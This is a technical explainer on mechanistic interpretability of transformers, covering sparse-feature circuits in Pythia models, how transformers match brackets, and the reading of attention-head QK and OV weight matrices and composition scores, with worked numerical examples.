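The tree includes only features in the residual stream, so it doesn't show the attention and MLP steps between layers. If ablating the "(" feature in layer 3 weakens a feature in layer 4, an attention head may have carried the signal, an MLP may have computed something from it, or the stream may simply have passed it on.

Testing one feature at a time also can't show how features work together. Suppose a target has an activation of 10 when both an open-parenthesis feature and an acronym feature are active. The table shows what happens under three possible rules.

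| Rule | Both active | Without open parenthesis | Without acronym | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target needs both | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each adds 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The search would draw two edges under each of the first two rules. The edges would be thicker under the first rule, but the tree would not show that the features matter only when they are active together. Under the third rule, the search would draw no edges, for the same reason that ACDC misses one of two redundant heads.

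Finally, the dictionaries don't capture everything in the residual stream. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the model became about as uncertain as if choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. Any part of the parenthesis computation that relies on the lost information can't appear in the tree.

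Better training can reduce this loss. In the announcement's preliminary results for GPT-2 Small, perplexity increased by only 2.6 for layer 4 when the training objective included KL divergence. This is a different model and dataset, so the two increases aren't directly comparable. According to the announcement, some of the missing information may not be stored as directions, in which case a larger dictionary of directions wouldn't recover it.

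### Could the weights give a formula for each feature?

The tree needs contexts and many runs of the model. Riggs hoped that researchers could instead work out what a feature is from the weights. His example was a feature that "is just" 0.5 times the acronym features plus 2.3 times the open parenthesis feature:

$$c_{\text{new}} = 0.5\,c_{\text{acronym}} + 2.3\,c_{\text{(}} .$$

If the acronym feature has a strength of 4 and the open parenthesis feature a strength of 2, the new feature would have a strength of $2 + 4.6 = 6.6$.

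A formula like this, read from the weights, would be much more useful than a tree because it wouldn't depend on a sample of text. It would also let a researcher predict a new feature's meaning before looking at any text that activates it. Riggs proposed using the weights to connect residual stream features to features of the MLP's output. If that failed, he suggested trying features of the MLP's neurons, measured after the nonlinear function.

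In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe passing a layer 4 feature through the MLP and comparing the result with the features in layer 5. They found no meaningful connections, and suspected that a single feature is too unlike the MLP's usual inputs. They also didn't know how to apply the idea to attention, where the result depends on which token position holds the feature. In a comment under the announcement, one of the authors says they hadn't found a weight-based method because the nonlinearity means one can't simply multiply features by the MLP's input matrix and match the results. The author suggests multiplying activations by gradients instead.

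### Scoring features with gradients

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a gradient method of this kind. They also studied Pythia-70M, but trained autoencoders on the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs as well as on the residual stream. A circuit can therefore include the steps between layers that are missing from the parenthesis tree. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, 64 times the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

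The graph also has error nodes for the 1–15% of the variance that the autoencoders missed. The features and errors together reproduce the model exactly.

Ablating features one at a time takes one model run per active feature. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) say in *circuit-tracer* that this takes a lot of compute even for small models. Marks and colleagues instead start from the same estimate as EAP, multiplying the change in a feature's strength by the slope of the metric $m$. When there is no corrupted prompt, they use the change that would set the strength to 0. The estimate understates effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they use integrated gradients with ten steps in their experiments.

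An edge needs one more slope, for how much the earlier feature $u$ changes the later feature $d$. If $c$ is a feature's strength on the clean prompt and $c'$ its strength on the corrupted one, the simplest estimate for the edge is

$$(c_u' - c_u)\,\frac{\partial c_d}{\partial c_u}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial c_d} .$$

If the first feature falls by 3 and the two slopes are 0.8 and 0.5, the edge's score is $-3 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = -1.2$.

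The score of an edge between two residual stream features needs a correction, because part of the effect may pass through an MLP or attention feature that has its own edges in the graph, and that part would otherwise be counted twice. If 0.3 of the slope of 0.8 comes from such paths, only 0.5 belongs to the direct edge, and its score is $-3 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.75$. The method keeps the nodes and edges whose scores are above chosen thresholds.

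These scores estimate the effect on the model's prediction, which the parenthesis tree doesn't measure. Hanna and colleagues describe these estimates as lower in quality than real ablations. The scores also depend on the prompts, so they don't provide the general formula that Riggs wanted.

### Circuits for subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of sentence in which the verb has to agree with the subject. Fewer than 100 feature nodes reproduced most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to reproduce half. They measured this from layer 2 onwards, because many early features respond to specific words and can't be expected to work on new ones. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the model's performance on the task, while the neuron circuits required ablating hundreds.

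The comparison with neurons may be unfair. Marks and colleagues count any coordinate of a vector as a neuron, including coordinates that don't come from a nonlinear function. Arora and colleagues found much smaller neuron circuits when they used the activations inside the MLP. The feature circuits also benefited from the error nodes, each of which can carry as much information as a whole vector. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those for MLPs and attention did less damage.

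Marks and colleagues inspected a smaller circuit by hand to see how the model handles a sentence such as "The athlete that the managers like". They identified two pathways. In the first, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote verbs that match. In the second, other features detect the boundary of the clause "that the managers like" and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. The model handled phrases such as "near the cars" in much the same way.

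This explanation is easy to follow, but the circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that it accounted for about a fifth of the model's performance on the task. Marks and colleagues had set a high threshold to keep the circuit small enough for a person to read, which left 86 nodes.

### Using the features to change a model

Using the features to make a predictable change is a better test of whether people have understood them. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore learn gender instead of profession. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time.

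They found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier, looked at what each feature responds to, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Ablating those 55 changed the results as follows.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% |

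Marks and colleagues made these changes without using labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. They couldn't do the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to ablate, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5%. The successful intervention on features is stronger evidence for them than the agreement circuits are, because it relied on the researchers' interpretations.

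Marks and colleagues also automated the choice of behaviours. They used an existing method to group pieces of text by the model's activations and gradients, then applied their own method to find a circuit for each of thousands of groups. In one group, the model continues patterns such as "A3 … A" with "4". Its circuit includes features that recognise the repeated pattern and copy the "3", along with features that promote the next number. In another group, the model predicts "to" after different kinds of words, and its circuit contains two separate mechanisms. Marks and colleagues consider how to evaluate these groups and circuits an open problem.

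## How do transformers match brackets?

The feature tree in the last section lists some causes of a ")" in Pythia-70M, but doesn't explain how a model tracks which bracket to close. Researchers often study this with strings made only of brackets, where a simple procedure always gives the right answer.

### Bracket languages

A Dyck language is the set of all correctly nested strings of one or more types of bracket. With two types, "[()]" belongs to the language and "([)]" doesn't. The depth at position $i$ is the number of brackets that are still open after it:

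$$\text{depth}(i) = \text{open brackets up to } i \;-\; \text{closed brackets up to } i .$$

Researchers usually set a maximum depth $D$, since sentences and code rarely nest very deeply. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) cite earlier proofs that a transformer of fixed size can process Dyck languages only when their nesting depth is limited.

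An ordinary program would solve the task with a stack. It adds each open bracket to the top of a list and removes it when its closing bracket appears. The next closing bracket must match the top one, so at most one type of closing bracket is correct at any point, although another open bracket is usually allowed too.

### Count the depth, then look back

A transformer has no stack, but Yao, Peng and colleagues showed in *Self-attention networks can process bounded hierarchical languages* (2021) that two layers are enough to match brackets when the nesting depth is bounded. The first layer records the type and depth of the bracket at each position. The second attends to the most recent unmatched open bracket. In the string "[ ] ( [ ]", that bracket is "(", so the next closing bracket has to be ")".

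| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | [ | ] | ( | [ | ] |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One simple way for the first layer to count depth is to attend equally to all positions so far, with a value of +1 for an open bracket and −1 for a closed one. At position 5 the average is

$$\frac{1 - 1 + 1 + 1 - 1}{5} = \frac15 .$$

Multiplying by the position number gives a depth of 1, and an MLP can approximate this multiplication if the residual stream also contains the position.

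The second layer needs the latest open bracket at the current depth. Positions 1 and 3 both hold open brackets at depth 1, and position 3 is later. The "[" at position 4 is later still, but its depth is 2, so it must already have been closed.

To let a head compare depths, Yao and colleagues represent depth $d$ by the vector

$$(\cos\theta_d,\ \sin\theta_d), \qquad \theta_d = \arctan\frac{d}{D + 2 - d} .$$

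The dot product of two such vectors is largest when the depths are equal. With $D = 4$, it is 1 for two positions at depth 1 and 0.965 for depths 1 and 2. Suppose a head attends only to open brackets and scores each by 100 times this dot product plus its position number. The scores at positions 1, 3 and 4 are then 101, 103 and 100.5, so position 3 scores highest. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant puts nearly all the attention on position 3. The head copies the type "(" to the current position, and the MLP turns it into a prediction of ")". Attention that picks out the last unmatched open bracket in this way is called stack-like.

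### Two tests in a small classifier

Training doesn't have to produce this algorithm. Researchers trained a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer to classify strings of up to 40 round parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, then reverse-engineered it. Unlike a language model, it processes the whole string at once, so its heads can attend in both directions.

The researchers concluded that the transformer uses roughly two tests, both based on a height that starts at 0 at the right-hand end of the string. Going left, the height rises by 1 for each ")" and falls by 1 for each "(". The string is balanced if the height ends at 0 and never drops below 0.

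| String | Heights from right to left | Finishes at 0 | Never below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes |
|)( | −1, 0, 1, 0 | yes | no |
|) | 1, 2, 1 | no | yes |
| (() | 1, 0, −1 | no | no |

A head in the first layer attends about equally to the current position and every later one, and writes opposite vectors for "(" and ")". The sum of these vectors gives the share of open parentheses in the rest of the string, which is one half when the height is 0. MLPs in the first two layers convert this share into a pass or fail at each position. Two later heads carry the result of the equal-count test to the position where the model makes its decision, and a third checks whether the never-below-zero test passed everywhere.

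To check this account, the researchers replaced each of the three heads' outputs with that head's output on a random string that gave the same result on its supposed test. If the account is right, this shouldn't matter. The altered model recovered 88% of the difference in loss between shuffled predictions and the intact model. The researchers then found that the two equal-count heads also reject any string that starts with ")". Adding this to the account raised the recovered share to 93%. When they also specified how earlier parts of the model produce the inputs to all three heads, it fell to 72%.

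The first account scored 88% even though it left out part of what two of the heads do. On this kind of test, a wrong description loses little if it is highly correlated with the right one.

### Equal counts or true nesting?

A model that checked only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets would wrongly accept "())(". *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a 2025 paper, studied transformers trained without any strings like this, which have equal counts but incorrect nesting. The equal-count rule and the nesting rule therefore classified every training string the same way, so a model could get perfect training accuracy by learning either one.

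Wang and Murfet (2026) report in *Patterning* that these models fell into two clusters: one accepted the new strings (equal counting) and the other rejected them (true nesting). The share of models in each cluster depended on the architecture, the regularisation and the random starting weights.

A model's attention heads partly predict which rule it has learned. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* studied 180 models with two or three layers and classified certain heads as hierarchical from their behaviour on strings like those in training. Of the models that had such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the new strings, but only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had one. A hierarchical head is therefore good evidence of true nesting, but its absence is weak evidence against it.

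Wang and Murfet tried to control which rule a model learns by changing the training data. They theorise that, among solutions with equally low loss, training favours the one whose weights have more freedom to vary without raising the loss. They measured how individual training strings affect this freedom for each rule, generated more strings of the influential kinds, and trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

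| Training data | Average accuracy on the left-out strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

An "almost nested" string is correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Adding such strings made all 100 models count. An "almost equal" string has two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and its depth, counted from the left, is negative more often than positive. Adding these made nesting more common because they gave the weights of both solutions more freedom, and the nesting solution gained more. Wang and Murfet had meant to restrict the weights of the counting solution.

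Both rules reject all the added strings, so the strings gave the models no direct evidence of which rule was right. Adding them still changed which rule the models learned.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Pythia-1B learned something about matching brackets from ordinary text and code, without being trained specifically on bracket strings. Ji and colleagues tested it on strings with four types of bracket, scoring only the positions where the next token was a closing bracket. The model's top prediction was the correct bracket at about 60% of these positions. This understates its ability, because 77% of its errors were open brackets, which are usually legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first at 86% of positions.

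To find the circuit, they began with simpler strings that had two types of bracket. They set the output of each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs to zero in turn, and measured the change in the logit difference between the correct closing bracket and an incorrect one. They also started with an ablated model and greedily restored components until it regained 80% of the intact model's logit difference. After finding candidates with these two searches, they used attention patterns, path patching, linear probes and each component's direct effect on the logits to help assign roles to 26 components in five stages.

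| Stage | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The MLP and all eight heads in layer 0 | Encode the current bracket |
| 2 | The MLPs in layers 1–5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 | Update the stack |
| 3 | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 | Read which type of bracket to close |
| 4 | The MLP in layer 11 | Turn the type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | The MLPs in layers 13–15 | Shape the final prediction |

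The "stack" in stage 2 is a pattern in the residual stream. Ji and colleagues fitted the part of the stream that depends on the stack with

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(o_i + e_{i,t_i}\right),$$

where $d$ is the depth and $b$ is a constant vector. The vector $o_i$ marks slot $i$ of the stack as occupied, and $e_{i,t_i}$ gives the type of bracket in it. The four type vectors for a slot sum to zero, so they span three dimensions. Adding one for occupancy makes four per slot, or 24 for the six slots they fitted.

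They then removed only these 24 dimensions from the outputs of the eight stage 2 components. On 384 new strings, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is better evidence than ablating whole components, because it tests what information the components pass on as well as whether they matter.

A similar test supports the later stages. Ji and colleagues identified a three-dimensional subspace for choosing among the four closing brackets, and removing it from 11 heads and four MLPs reduced accuracy to 39.3%. But several of those heads are not in the five-stage circuit, so reading the stack is spread over more of the model than the table shows. The last three MLPs work against the correct bracket, since removing the answer subspace from any one of them raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

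The stack is also far from a perfect copy of a computer program's stack. A linear probe at layer 5 identified the type of the bottom bracket with 79% accuracy, but the fourth one up with only 50%. When Ji and colleagues kept only the directions for tokens, positions, the stack and the answer in the outputs of 24 components, the model retained 76% of its logit difference. It retained 90% with a similar number of directions chosen by principal component analysis, so these variables leave out a good deal of useful information.

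The circuit partly carries over to natural text. On 177 closing brackets in natural contexts, removing the stack subspace lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%. But Ji and colleagues found both the circuit and the subspace using artificial strings, and the model may also use other mechanisms when it has words or code to rely on.

### Why language models miscount parentheses

Errors in code are easier to study when the model has to choose how many parentheses to close at once. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts containing a request for code that prints a number, followed by the start of a nested expression such as "print(str(str(str(123". The models' tokenizers have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the correct next token here is "))))". All seven models, from GPT-2 Small to models with 7 billion parameters, got every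 prompt that needed one or two parentheses right. Most did badly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models scored 0% with four.

Rai and colleagues measured each head's and each neuron's direct contribution to the four logits. A component counted as correct on a prompt if it raised the right token's logit at least as much as the other three. Most useful components were reliable for only one number of parentheses. In CodeLlama-7B, 27 of the 1,024 heads reached 70% accuracy on one of the four tasks, six on two, and one on all four. That last head, in layer 30, had nearly 100% accuracy across the tasks, while the whole model averaged 96%.

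Neurons are more limited, because each can only add some multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. For one CodeLlama neuron, the vector lowers the logit of ")" and raises those of ")))" and "))))". When the multiplier is negative, the neuron raises the logit of ")" instead. It can therefore help predict either one closing parenthesis or four, but whenever it raises the logit of "))))", it also raises that of ")))".

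Errors can therefore occur even when a model has reliable components. Here is a made-up example in which the right token is "))))".

| Contribution to the logits | "))))" | ")))" |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable heads | 3 | 1 |
| Everything else | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 5 |
| Total with reliable heads doubled | 7 | 6 |

The model chooses ")))" at first, but doubling the output of the reliable heads corrects it.

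Rai and colleagues did much the same in real models, multiplying the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% at closing both three and four parentheses. With up to 60 heads boosted, every model reached about 100% on all four tasks, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. The models still closed one or two parentheses correctly, so the change didn't simply favour longer tokens.

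For comparison, they boosted the heads that activation patching ranked highest. This worked about as well in the larger models but not in most of the smaller ones. One reason is that patching also finds heads that move information between tokens at earlier stages. These heads can be necessary for a behaviour but still harm it when boosted. In GPT-2 Medium, boosting ten reliable heads gave almost perfect accuracy on four parentheses, but adding five of these intermediate heads reduced it to 4%.

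These results make competition between reliable and unreliable components a plausible explanation for the errors, but the prompts all came from a few simple templates. The method also treats the logits as a sum of separate contributions, so it can miss components that work by suppressing or changing others. In Pythia-6.9B, boosting either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to reach about 100% accuracy, so, as with redundant heads in earlier circuits, a successful intervention doesn't identify a unique mechanism.

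### Solving the task without stack-like attention

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that we can't reliably tell whether a transformer tracks nesting by checking for a head that attends to the last unmatched bracket.

They consider two-layer transformers whose first layer gives each position only the type and depth of its bracket, as in Yao's construction. Let $o$ and $c$ be the first layer's outputs for an open bracket and its partner, and let $q$ and $q'$ be its outputs for any two closed brackets from which the second layer might attend. Under mild assumptions, a model can predict optimally on strings of every length only if

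$$(o - c)^{\top} W_K^{\top} W_Q\,(q - q') = 0 ,$$

where $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the second layer's key and query matrices. In other words, the attention scores of an open bracket and its partner must differ by the same amount, whichever closed bracket the head attends from. Wen and colleagues also show that, with suitable embeddings and a suitable MLP, a model that meets this condition can predict optimally.

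The contributions of "(" and ")" to the second layer's attention output must cancel exactly, because a matched pair shouldn't affect later predictions. Inserting "()" thousands of times into a string doesn't have to change the correct answer, but if the contributions didn't cancel, the remainders would add up and eventually outweigh the one bracket that still matters. Normalisation would then make the output almost the same whatever that bracket was, and the model would get some strings wrong.

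Many attention patterns allow this, including one that attends equally to everything. In the string "[ ] ( [ ]", let the head's value for an open bracket of type $t$ at depth $d$ be a vector $v_{t,d}$, and let its partner's value be $-v_{t,d}$. The sum over the string is

$$v_{[,1} - v_{[,1} + v_{(,1} + v_{[,2} - v_{[,2} = v_{(,1} .$$

Only the unmatched "(" remains in the sum. With several unmatched brackets, the sum would contain a vector for each, and the MLP could use the current depth to pick out the last one. The model tracks nesting correctly even though its attention is uniform. Wen and colleagues also trained models with uniform attention, and these reached more than 99% accuracy.

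Exact cancellation is necessary only for perfect performance on strings of every length. For a model with a very small error on strings of length $N$, they prove only that the leftover from one matched pair, relative to the rest of the attention output, is at most a constant divided by $N$.

In their experiments, ordinary training usually didn't produce stack-like attention. They trained two-layer models with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns varied widely, even between models that differed only in their random starting weights. On one test string, the average squared difference between two models' patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Fixing the first layer's output to one particular encoding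 of type and depth reduced the difference to 0.24, but most of the patterns they saw with a fixed first layer weren't stack-like either.

How well matched pairs cancelled was more informative than how the attention looked. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, models with weaker cancellation tended to be less accurate. Wen and colleagues then penalized models during training for changing a prediction when extra matched pairs were added to the start of a string. This improved both the cancellation and the accuracy on long strings.

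An attention head can look meaningful without being relevant to the task. A one-layer transformer trained to copy bracket strings seemed to focus its attention on closing brackets. That pattern can't explain how the model copies an open bracket, which the residual stream can carry forward without any attention.

### What single parts can and can't tell us

A separate theorem extends the warning from attention patterns to weight matrices. Wen and colleagues prove that pruning a large transformer with random weights, by setting some of them to zero, can with high probability make it approximate any given smaller transformer. Two networks pruned this way can approximate different transformers yet have exactly the same values in any one chosen matrix, so we couldn't tell them apart by looking at that matrix alone.

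This result shows only what can exist, and it doesn't imply that the algorithms in trained models are hidden in this way. The hierarchical heads above show that one head can be useful evidence about models from a particular training setup. But we can't tell whether a model truly tracks nesting just from whether an attention pattern is flat, irregular or tidy. The bracket classifier's first head attends almost uniformly, and we can understand it only by following what later MLPs do with its output. In Pythia-1B, the layer 14 head that reads the stack attends most strongly to the matching open bracket in only about 18% of cases.

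Wen and colleagues say that their results don't contradict research on whole circuits. The Pythia-1B test, for example, removes a specific kind of information and measures the effect on the prediction, so it doesn't depend on what any head's attention pattern looks like. Wen and colleagues' experiments used small models trained only on brackets, so they don't show how much solutions vary among large language models.

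They also do not rule out learning from weights. The cancellation condition is itself a fact about weights, but checking it requires combining the first layer's outputs with the second layer's query and key matrices, rather than inspecting any single matrix.

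## What can be read from the weights along linear paths?

Elhage and colleagues developed a general method for combining matrices from different layers by multiplying all the matrices along a path through the model. They applied it to transformers with attention heads but no MLPs, where most steps are linear.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head has four weight matrices, but they act in pairs. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is the dot product of a query and a key:

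$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^{\top}(W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K .$$

The softmax exponentiates these scores and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get the attention weights $A_{ij}$. The head copies $A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ from position $j$, where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. So the QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from them.

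These products are easier to interpret than the separate matrices. Rotating all of a head's queries and keys in the same way would change $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but not $W_{QK}$ or the model's behaviour. In GPT-2 Small, each product is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64, because a head's queries, keys and values have 64 dimensions.

In a model with a single attention layer, we can extend the products all the way from tokens to logits. Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, $W_U$ the matrix that produces the logits, and $t_j$ a vector with a 1 for the token at position $j$ and 0 for every other token. The logits at position $i$ are

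$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j .$$

The first term is the prediction from the current token alone. In the second, $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for "(" and ")" is the amount that head $h$ adds to the logit of ")" for each unit of attention on "(". A similar table, $W_E^{\top} W^h_{QK} W_E$, contains the attention score from "beagle" to "(". Together, the tables describe three-token patterns such as "( … beagle )", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

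The tables can explain odd mistakes. Suppose a head promotes "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". It attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV matrix then raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". What the head copies from "keep" doesn't depend on the token it attends from, so it also promotes "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at".

Since nobody can read billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues summarise a table by its eigenvalues. If $Mv = \lambda v$ with $\lambda$ positive, attending to the combination of tokens $v$ raises the logits of that same combination, which is a kind of copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copy. However, positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. The matrix

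$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2.5 \\ 1.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5, but attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1.

Eigenvalues can help explain QK matrices too. One layer 1 head in GPT-2 Small attends from "cat" to "dog" and from "red" to "green", but hardly at all from a token to itself. *The Self-Hating Attention Head* traces this suppression to negative eigenvalues in the head's QK form, and describes adjusting those eigenvalues to change the strength of the suppression.

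Reading OV matrices also works in much larger models. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a search for heads whose OV matrices encode at least 15% of the known word pairs for some relation. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads passed, compared with 5 of 1,200 random matrices whose entries had the same mean and spread. No random matrices passed in five larger models, including Llama-3.1 70B.

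### Computing a virtual weight

Suppose an early component writes the direction $u$ to the residual stream with strength $c$, and a later component reads the direction $v$. If $x$ is everything else in the stream, the later component reads

$$v^{\top}(x + cu) = v^{\top}x + c\,v^{\top}u .$$

If an earlier component writes along direction $u$ and a later one reads along direction $v$, the virtual weight between them is $v^{\top}u$. For example, if $u = (2, 1)$ and $v = (3, -1)$, the virtual weight is $3 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 5$. If the earlier component writes with strength 0.5, it adds 2.5 to what the later component reads, however many layers lie between the two. If the directions were perpendicular, it would add nothing.

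When the information has to move between tokens, an OV matrix goes in the middle. Say the early component writes $u$ at "(" and the later one reads $v$ at "beagle", and the head between them has an OV matrix that swaps the two coordinates. The virtual weight is now

$$v^{\top} W_{OV}\, u = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = 1 .$$

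If the head puts 0.8 of its attention on "(", the early component adds $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 0.4$. The virtual weight is the same in every text, but the head's attention to "(" varies.

### Query, key and value composition

A head in a later layer can use an earlier head's output in three ways. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ without the earlier head's output, and $o_i$ that output. The later head's attention score is

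$$(x_i + o_i)^{\top} W_{QK}\,(x_j + o_j) = x_i^{\top}W_{QK}x_j + o_i^{\top}W_{QK}x_j + x_i^{\top}W_{QK}o_j + o_i^{\top}W_{QK}o_j .$$

In the second term, the earlier head changes the later head's query, which is query composition (Q-composition). In the third it changes the key (K-composition), and in the last it changes both. In value composition (V-composition), which doesn't affect the scores, the later head copies something that the earlier head has already moved, so the pair acts like one head with the OV matrix $W^2_{OV}W^1_{OV}$ (the superscripts number the heads). For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token can together bring information from the token two positions earlier.

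To measure how strongly two heads compose, Elhage and colleagues use

$$\frac{\|M\,W^1_{OV}\|_F}{\|M\|_F\,\|W^1_{OV}\|_F},$$

where $M$ is $(W^2_{QK})^{\top}$ for Q-composition, $W^2_{QK}$ for K-composition and $W^2_{OV}$ for V-composition. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score ranges from 0, when the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes, to 1.

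### How the weights make an induction head

Induction heads depend on K-composition. Take the tokens "Durs", "ley", "and", "Durs", where the model should predict "ley" next.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Durs | ley | and | Durs |
| Copied from the previous position | – | Durs | ley | and |

The first-layer head has copied each token's identity one position forward. The second-layer head's query for "Durs" at position 4 therefore matches the key at position 2 rather than position 1, and the head copies "ley" from there.

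This account makes two predictions about the weights. The first-layer head moves a token's embedding through $W^1_{OV}$, and the second-layer head compares the result with its query through $W^2_{QK}$. The table

$$W_E^{\top}\,W^2_{QK}\,W^1_{OV}\,W_E$$

should therefore give high scores when the two tokens are the same. The second head's own table, $W_U W^2_{OV} W_E$, should copy. Elhage and colleagues checked both tables by their eigenvalues. All the induction heads were near the extreme on both measures, with almost entirely positive eigenvalues.

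They had first noticed these heads because of their high K-composition scores, but a high score doesn't imply positive eigenvalues, so the check isn't circular. Multiplying a matrix by −1 flips the sign of every eigenvalue without changing the matrix's norm.

### Why the scores need a baseline

Two unrelated heads still get a score above zero. If the earlier head writes in directions that are random relative to the later head, the average squared score is $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. With 768 dimensions, a typical score is about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, so a pair that scores 0.03 composes less than expected by chance. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

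Their published diagram of these scores had a separate problem. It showed significant composition only between the induction heads and a single previous-token head, partly because of a bug. To save time, their software had rearranged the order of the matrices in a product. This is safe for eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. For example, with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

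the norm of $AB$ is 1 and the norm of $BA$ is 0. The corrected diagram still shows the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The mechanism they had described was real, but the full circuit was less simple.

Even with a baseline, the score has a weakness. It gives more weight to the directions that a head amplifies most, as Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They measure only how much the subspace that one head writes to overlaps with the subspace that another reads from. Their score, the projection kernel, is

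$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_k ,$$

where $m$ is the dimension of each subspace and $\theta_k$ are the angles between the best-matched pairs of directions. If two subspaces share exactly five perpendicular directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the score is 5. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 Small's stream overlap by $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ on average.

In a two-layer attention-only model, this measure clearly picked out both previous-token heads that feed the main induction head. The composition score was high for only one of them, and it was also relatively high for many other pairs of heads.

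### Channels with one or two dimensions

In larger models, the composition score can fail. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed it for pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier experiments on the IOI task had shown to interact. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones.

The reason may be that a head can send many signals, of which a given later head uses only one or two. Singular value decomposition (SVD) separates them by writing a matrix as

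$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\,u_k v_k^{\top},$$

where the $v_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_k$. Each component reads one direction $v_k$, multiplies it by a strength $s_k$, and writes one direction $u_k$. We can then compute a composition score for each component separately.

To see how much this can help, suppose all 64 components of each head have strength 1. The later head fully reads one of the earlier head's output directions, and the other 63 overlap with the directions it reads only as much as random directions would.

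| | Composition score |
|---|---|
| Whole head, no real connection | 0.036 |
| Whole head, one real connection | 0.039 |
| The connected component alone | 0.125 |

The connection barely changes the score for the whole head, but the component that carries it scores more than three times the random level.

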